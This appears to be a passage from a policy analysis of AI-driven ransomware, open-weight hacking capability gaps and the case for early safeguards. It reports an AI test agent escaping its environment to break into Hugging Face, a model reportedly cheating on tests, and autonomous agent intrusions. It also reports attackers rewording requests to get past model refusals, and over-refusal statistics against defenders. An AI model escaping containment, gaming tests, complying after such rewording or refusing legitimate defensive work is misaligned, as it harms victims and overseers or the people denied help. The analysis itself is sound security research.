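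In the same month, an agent attacked OpenCode, an AI programming platform, continuously for at least 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

People in the industry started calling the surge "Black October". The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacking victims, reached full capacity on 29 October and began turning clients away. Some attackers were also overloaded. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that one American company that tried to give in to a ransom demand was told, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently".

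It is uncertain how much of the surge AI caused. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that not all security firms agree with this account of the surge. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes how defenders were also dealing with a flood of newly discovered flaws and false alarms, and false alarms take up investigators' time even though no attack has happened.

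Ransomware was already increasing before October. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counted 38% more reported incidents in the third quarter than in the second. Among cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in, the share that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14% to 28%. Agents testing internet-facing systems in bulk would produce this pattern, but so would attackers using ordinary scanners on 2026's much larger supply of known flaws.

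### Are 84% of ransomware attacks linked to AI?

The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey by a company that sells protection for log-in systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, gives the sample as 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

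The 84% is a share of the victims who answered, although Semperis presents it as a share of attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the respondents' organisations had been hit more than once in the past year. A company that suffered three attacks and suspected AI in only one may have answered yes.

"Linked" is also very broad. Semperis counts attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also found that 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack and 44% said that attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI systems. Those two figures add up to 84%, though Semperis does not say that it calculated the total that way. Misusing a company's chatbot to find passwords is a real problem, but an attacker can do it without an AI model of their own.

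The larger difficulty is that victims can rarely see which tools the attacker used. Bitdefender had weeks' worth of evidence from the schools attack and still could not say which model was involved or whether a person was pasting in its answers. An IT manager who receives an unusually well-written phishing email is much less able to tell whether AI was involved.

Other sources support a weaker claim. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports a different survey in which two thirds of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective, but these victims were also guessing. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which draws on investigated cases, concluded that the hype about AI had not brought "a sea change for practical defense".

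Most victims in the survey believe AI played some part, but this does not show that agents ran 84% of ransomware attacks. The true figure is probably much lower, since even among the attackers in Anthropic's sample, all of whom were using AI to attack, only 6.5% used it to move through a network.

### CSIS's objections and what overtook them

CSIS argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, and that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational". It considers GTG-1002 significant, but also one of the first confirmed cases and probably the work of a state. CSIS wrote its analysis after Anthropic announced the Mythos model in April 2026, and apparently before Sysdig's investigation.

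CSIS considered another case more typical, in which one capable person broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but within 40 minutes the attacker had got around the refusal and was attacking live systems. The attacker directed every stage, and the models sped up the scouting of hundreds of servers and the work on exploits.

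The word "aspirational" is now out of date, because between June and October 2026 agents ran an attack on a production database and broke into about 100 companies. Such operations are also no longer limited to well-resourced groups, as shown by a budget of $5,000 and an operator who lost the encryption key. CSIS also wrote that people remained central to directing AI and checking its output. People still choose the targets, but nobody seems to have checked each step in the October attacks.

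The paper's main argument has held up well. Clark found that none of the individual techniques the JADEPUFFER agent used was new, and Baciu says the same of the tools used in the schools attack. Both intrusions relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

CSIS was also right that output from AI models contains serious errors. It cited two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, that had the same encryption flaws because both came from templates produced by WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. JADEPUFFER's lost key was a similar mistake a few months later. This objection will probably weaken as models improve, since saving a key is easy and an agent can test whether its decryption works.

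CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, but this is still unsettled. The 3AM affiliate fits that description. JADEPUFFER is a poor fit, but its operator failed to set up a working ransom, as CSIS would have predicted. A series of unskilled attackers who get paid would count against the theory, but no such series is on record.

### Models, scaffolds or know-how

Access to capable models has spread. Attackers can buy a subscription, download an open-weight model, or use somebody else's account. JADEPUFFER's agent searched its first victim's server for keys to AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. An attacker who runs an agent on stolen keys pays almost nothing for it. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* reports that by mid-2026 there was a busy trade in such keys and in chatbots adapted for crime.

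There is less evidence for scaffolds. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, had not yet seen anyone selling a packaged toolkit for attacks by agents, but it expected that within six to twelve months agents would change how ransomware affiliates work. Free testing tools such as HexStrike AI already do some of what such a toolkit would do, and GTG-1002 built its scaffold largely from a commercial product and open-source software.

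Some criminals are building their own agent systems. Daily Security Review's *Sophos* describes one that Sophos found on a customer's network, in which several AI agents shared the work of writing and testing ransomware. It had produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways to avoid detection. A skilled group could sell the tools such a system makes or the system itself, much as Blackhole's author rented out his exploit kit.

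No public report shows a scaffold passing from a state to criminals. The two 2025 campaigns used the same product, Claude Code, within about two months of each other, and the criminal was stopped before the state campaign became known. This looks more like two groups having the same idea than one copying the other. Shared code would be better evidence of copying, as it was with the near-identical Internet Explorer exploits, but investigators seldom see an attacker's scaffold.

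Know-how is the hardest to trace because much of it now comes with the model. The median account in Anthropic's study used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. The person behind the account may have learned none of them. Such a person loses the ability when a provider bans them, unless another model can replace it, while someone who learned to attack networks from Conti's leaked manuals would have kept the skill.

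A model does not automatically supply an understanding of an attack's purpose. JADEPUFFER's agent repaired a failed login in half a minute, then discarded the key, the only thing the victim might have paid for. An experienced extortionist would have told the agent to keep it, and that know-how fits in one sentence.

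## How soon frontier hacking ability reaches everyone

When an attacker uses an AI agent, most of the hacking skill comes from the model. How soon ordinary criminals gain the abilities of today's best models therefore depends largely on when they can get an equally good model.

Ordinary attackers can sometimes get frontier hacking ability at once. When a developer releases a closed model to the public, anyone can subscribe that day, limited only by the price and the developer's safeguards. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed a simulated attack on a company network, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it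 only to selected organisations, so that defenders would have a head start.

Open weights usually take longer to arrive. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). These waits are short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

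### Measuring the open-weight gap

The open-weight gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with the same measured ability. In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of this gap for hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as website flaws and cryptography. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight would normally need more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

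AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and covers about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

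AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

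DeepSeek's advantage was its price. At advertised rates, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services.

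The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker also started with access to the network. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other groups have found similar gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a gap of four months. Lyptus Research, which rates tasks by how long they take a person, found a gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of task that the best models could handle also doubled every 5.7 months, so an open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as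 those the best closed model of the day could.

The gap in hacking ability can differ from the gap in general ability, which has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose general ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its ability to work as an agent. Both are newer than the models GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's hacking tests.

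All these measurements are retrospective. GLM-5.2's results showed how long ago closed models had reached its level, but not how long open-weight models would take to reach the level of the best closed model in June. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek R1 matched after 4.3 months. It is unclear whether that figure describes the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 caught up. According to the same analysis, the first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so luck tends to favour closed models and make the gap look longer than it is.

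### A forecast for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models trail it by the four to seven months AISI measured, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026.

AISI measured this gap using open-weight models that had caught up with closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then brought large jumps in hacking ability in April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open-weight models would replicate those jumps.

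Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. An open-weight developer that kept to the old trend would need those seven months on top of the usual gap, or 11 to 14 months in total, and would reach parity in exploit development between March and June 2027. The forecast of August to November 2026 depends on open-weight developers being able to match Mythos Preview's jump.

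### Kimi K3 fell short

Kimi K3 came out three months after the Mythos announcement and was clearly weaker than the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

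Kimi K3 was further behind in writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that could run an attacker's own code. Kimi K3 did this for none of them, although it got further than GLM-5.2 on the intermediate steps. An open-weight model had therefore completed the network attack once within about four months of Mythos Preview, but was still far behind that model in developing exploits.

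The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers the hypothesis that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the weak exploit results. A US government science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, restricting access to Mythos Preview may have slowed Moonshot down, because few people could collect the model's outputs.

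Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, was more favourable in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It has a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and by the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model had solved any of them. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one. Irregular thought the model still lagged, more in the reliability needed for long operations than in basic security knowledge.

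### GLM-5.3 arrived on schedule

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, using practice hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the forecast had come true. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time before attackers had similar models, and the researchers wrote that "those models have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude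 models. Anthropic has an interest in how people see GLM-5.3, a free model from its competitor Z.ai, so outside evidence is useful.

Several other groups also found large gains. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to develop exploit code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios and solved three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

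The strongest evidence comes from an Epoch AI experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. GLM-5.3 was given these fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the browser's current version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, it also had to find and use a flaw that nobody had published.

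GLM-5.3 failed in similar attempts on Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 on them. Irregular also examined successful runs from a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, and found that the model's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of them. Tests on familiar code, including known flaws, may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on unfamiliar software. Closed models also rely on memory, so this may not change the gap much.

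Epoch AI's index of hacking ability gives a less dramatic result than its Firefox experiment. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with that model.

Open-weight developers evidently matched much of Mythos Preview's jump in ability within the forecast window, at least in building exploits. The slower forecast, which expected them to reach parity in exploit development in 2027, now seems to have underestimated their progress. But it is too early to say that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview across all kinds of hacking.

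The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to do the same between about April and July 2027. It could happen slightly sooner, because this estimate counts from AISI's report on 1 December rather than the models' release.

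### Lambert's doubts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in April that people were exaggerating the danger of an open-weight Mythos. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* gives several reasons why such a model might be slow to arrive or hard to use:

- Mythos Preview was probably much larger than any open-weight model, and larger models bring new training problems.
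- Training it may have required expert security knowledge that other developers lacked.
- It probably depended on a sophisticated scaffold as well as its weights.
- Running a model with 8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) would take around 100 high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would exclude many attackers.

Lambert said he was unsure about the second reason. He thought a model might learn most of what it needed from programming, which has plenty of public data, and he expected open-weight models to stay fairly close to the frontier there.

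The arguments about size and running costs have become less convincing. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article. Lambert based his cost estimate on a model 25 times larger, though that size was a guess. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing to attack one version of Firefox, and the October campaign cost far less, at roughly $50 per company.

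His point about scaffolds has held up better. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research before and during the attacks, partly to build a realistic test environment and do preliminary runs. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few such hackers have that much money or the patience to experiment. The consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that testing models alone understates the risk, which increasingly comes from the combination of a model, its tools and its scaffold.

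By the autumn Lambert had accepted that an open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and argued instead that it did less harm than people had feared. He wrote that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. After Black October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He also wrote that the Firefox exploit would be only one step in an attack, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

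The October attacks are weak evidence against his view, because AI's role in the wider surge is uncertain and the attacker who broke into about 100 companies used DeepSeek models, not GLM-5.3.

### From published weights to criminal use

Criminals don't necessarily use a model as soon as they can. The delay was about three weeks for ChatGPT and two months for Claude Code. Leaked tools took between about a week and more than seven months to reach new criminals.

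The October campaign may be another example, though public accounts do not say which DeepSeek models the attacker used. V4-Pro came out around April 2026 and the campaign began on 25 September, so if the attacker used V4-Pro, the delay was about five months. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost a month by then. The attacker may have preferred DeepSeek because it was much cheaper, or may have built the scaffold before GLM-5.3 came out.

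Criminals may not need a frontier model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that agents on privately run models could help with many tasks at once. One person could manage a team of agents through the stages of a break-in.

The first known use of an open-weight model by commodity actors will probably come two to five months after its release. A ready-made scaffold would bring the delay closer to two months. Epoch AI's team had a working method against Firefox within two months of getting GLM-5.3's weights, but the team had skilled staff and a large budget.

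This puts the first known criminal use of GLM-5.3 between late October 2026 and late January 2027. There seems to be no well-documented case yet, though one may already have happened unnoticed.

### Six to twelve months

Adding the two delays gives an estimate for how long ordinary criminals take to get and use an ability after a closed model first has it:

| How criminals get the ability | Wait for a usable model | Further delay before first known criminal use | Total |
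|---|---|---|---|
| Through a public service whose safeguards they can get past | None | 3 weeks to 2 months | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Through open weights, if the gap stays the same | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Through open weights, if developers cannot match a jump like that of Mythos | 11 to 14 months | 2 to 5 months | 13 to 19 months |

The middle row is the best general estimate for a closed model that its developer restricts or protects well. For Mythos Preview, it gives October 2026 to April 2027. This range is a judgement based on a few well-known cases and could easily be wrong by several months. It also covers only first use. Widespread use may take another year or more, since about fifteen months passed between the first known criminal use of an agent in live operations and the October 2026 campaign.

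Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the delay by removing hacking skills before they publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark results showed that the model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs. If so, the removal made the model less dangerous but still left it better at such attacks than what criminals could already get. Someone with the weights may also be able to train the missing skills back in.

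A widely available scaffold would probably shorten the delay, as leaks of ready-to-run tools did. The Firefox team spent most of its money on research and preparation, and another attacker could avoid much of that cost by copying a finished system.

Faster updates would give criminals less time to use the exploits a capable model produces, but would not keep them from getting the model. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had found by releasing Firefox 159 on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which still leaves attackers several days to use an exploit that takes 12 hours to build.

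## The argument for putting safeguards in place early

The case for putting safeguards in place before there is clear evidence of widespread misuse has five premises:

1. Commodity actors will get the hacking ability of today's best AI models.
2. The delay will be short.
3. Safeguards take time to build.
4. Safeguards on closed models reduce harm as long as those models are better than anything attackers can get elsewhere.
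5. Deploying a safeguard a month late costs more than deploying it a month early.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a provider that waits for misuse before it starts building safeguards will deploy them too late. If premises 4 and 5 are also true, deploying too late is a worse mistake than deploying too early.

### Why the ability will spread

Some hacking techniques, most clearly Stuxnet-style sabotage, have never reached ordinary criminals. Premise 1 is easier to defend because it concerns a model's general ability. Someone who downloads a capable model gets all its skills at once, whether or not they know how to use them.

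The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model of the day costs more and more, but once one developer has reached a certain level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A rule about the most advanced models therefore affects only a few companies with huge computing clusters, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, affects more people every year.

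*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of falling training costs. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Premise 1 would be false only if every developer of a capable open-weight model removed the model's hacking skills before publication and nobody trained them back in. Moonshot says it removed them from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

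Premise 2 is less certain. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and criminals probably need a few more months to put a new model to use. Misuse of a closed model that anyone can subscribe to may begin within weeks.

Forecasts of AI ability have a mixed record. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the leading models then scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. The Forum, an industry body, concludes that recent progress follows the long-term trend. But AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023, so accurate forecasts of programming ability may not carry over to hacking. An error of three or four months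 would also equal most of the delay the provider is trying to predict.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

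Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models. She accepts that each of these may be useful, but thinks they can't permanently stop a given ability from spreading. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

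This is an argument against permanent restriction, but Toner supports limited measures that delay wide availability. Safeguards on a public closed model are one such measure. Without them, the buffer would end on launch day, because attackers could subscribe. The other way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast a capability before it appears, so that preparation can start sooner.

Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. Someone might make models that are already public much better at hacking, for example with a better scaffold. Critical infrastructure may also be too hard to fix in time.

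Bernardi and colleagues argue that people can use the time for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its development and spread as given. This is similar to preparing for a warmer climate, as distinct from cutting emissions.

The path to harm can be divided into five steps: a developer creates a capability, people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. A provider's safeguards work mainly at the first two steps. Adaptation works at the other three, by discouraging the dangerous use (avoidance), making it less likely to succeed (defence) or limiting the damage (remedy). For ransomware, arrests are avoidance, patching is defence, and working backups are a remedy.

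Adaptation is a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the result. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this. They note that measures against smoking took decades even after people widely understood the danger, far longer than any likely adaptation buffer. They recommend releasing powerful models in stages to give society more time.

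### How long safeguards take to build

The best public evidence for premise 3 comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners, and it relies on safeguards to keep the public from using its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

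Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic says weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Waiting until misuse appears may be risky, even though Anthropic built a new classifier in under three weeks. Anthropic already had a large team, a working set of classifiers and a description of exactly what to block. The new classifier also made the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that tuning a classifier takes time and repeated attempts, because developers have to reduce mistaken blocks without missing dangerous requests.

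Identity checks seem to take longer to put in place. The export controls covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. After the relaunch, Anthropic said Fable 5 would block some routine work of security professionals until the company had better ways to give access only to trustworthy users.

There seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to build a full set of safeguards from scratch. Premise 3 is well supported for identity checks and for a provider's first classifiers, but less well supported for an experienced provider that only has to extend its existing safeguards.

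### Do open weights make safeguards pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He says that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. He thinks governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on their own computer.

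His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the attacker's working files, which included his CV. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out how to attack. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the attacker reworded the request and stressed that he had permission, and the model went ahead.

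These safeguards were nearly useless against him. According to Uren, this was because legitimate and criminal hacking look the same unless the provider knows the user's intent. But a provider can avoid judging intent by blocking an activity for everyone. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, exploit development and lateral movement this way, even though security professionals do all three. Claiming to have permission shouldn't get a user past such a block, although another trick might.

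Safeguards can also hold attackers back when the models they switch to are less capable. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had similar technical depth to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on limited tasks. But in one set of tests, it solved none of the long attack scenarios, while the closed models did better. An attacker who had to switch to GLM-5.2 would therefore have lost some ability. GLM-5.3 has since solved three of Irregular's scenarios, so the loss is now smaller.

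Saxe, who is also sceptical of restrictions, gives another reason to think that closed models' safeguards have helped. Before GLM-5.2, criminals who used the best models had to accept that the provider was logging their activity and might later expose their methods and targets. He thinks this risk limited their use of agents. He gives no figures, but the argument is plausible.

Logging and blocking protect little once attackers can download an equally good model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Zhuo and colleagues add that access controls fail even for a closed model if someone leaks the model or independently reproduces it.

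Premise 4 is therefore true, but only for a while. Suppose that criminals start misusing a closed model two months after its release, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after seven. A safeguard that is ready at launch prevents misuse for five months, while one added after six months does so for only one. Uren is right that the protection won't last, but that makes it more important to start on time.

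### Denying attackers or arming defenders

Saxe thinks helping defenders adopt AI matters more than keeping it from attackers. He wants the best models to reach security teams and the companies that make the products they use, even if some attackers get access too. He also argues that defenders have fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers have exploited new zero-days.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restrictions can give defenders a few months at most, so the urgent task is to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from that work.

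Defenders can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search open-source software through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75, or about 14%. Some of the reports were presumably recent, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Aspen Digital still prefers helping defenders to restricting models, and says that besides the model itself, defenders need training and people who can check its findings.

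A better model doesn't remove this bottleneck, and may make it worse by finding more flaws. Safeguards can give maintainers the time they need. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla. Given the 14%, many open-source projects probably need longer.

Governments have to divide their money and attention between restrictions and defence, so the Stimson Center's warning applies to them. It applies less to an AI company, whose spending on classifiers doesn't come out of a hospital's security budget. A company's restrictions conflict with defence when its safeguards block defenders.

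Safeguards hindered defenders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later revealed that the intruder was an agent it had been testing, which had escaped from its test environment.

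Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign uses that Fable 5 should allow, so a similar refusal from that model would be a mistake rather than a policy, but it would still hinder defenders during an attack.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

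The most detailed evidence on mistaken refusals comes from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that the students made to three AI models. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, but none for log analysis. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

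Requests in which students said they were authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other requests. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The hacker in Addis Ababa made similar claims to newer models, and they gave him what he asked for. Anyone can claim to have permission, so a provider needs a better way to tell defenders from attackers.

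Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards divert requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who never ask about security, so the share is presumably much higher for those who do. Safeguards also hinder research on the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or diverted their test questions, or because they didn't want Anthropic to keep those questions for 30 days.

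Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh these costs, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses / number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a legitimate use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught legitimate use)

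If the product is more than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs.

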